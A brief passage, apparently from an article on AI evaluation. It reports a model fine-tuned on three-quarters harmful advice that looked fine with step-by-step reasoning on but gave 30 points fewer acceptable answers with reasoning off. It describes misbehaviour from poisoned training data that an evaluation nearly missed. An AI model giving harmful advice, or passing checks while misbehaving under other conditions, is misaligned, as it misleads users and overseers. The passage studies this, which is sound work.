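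The null result for the model trained on three-quarters harmful advice is unusually strong by the standards of most agent evaluations. But the model reasoned step by step before answering. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off and asked the same questions, its share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than that of the model trained on correct advice. The narrow interval was accurate but applied only to the model with reasoning on.
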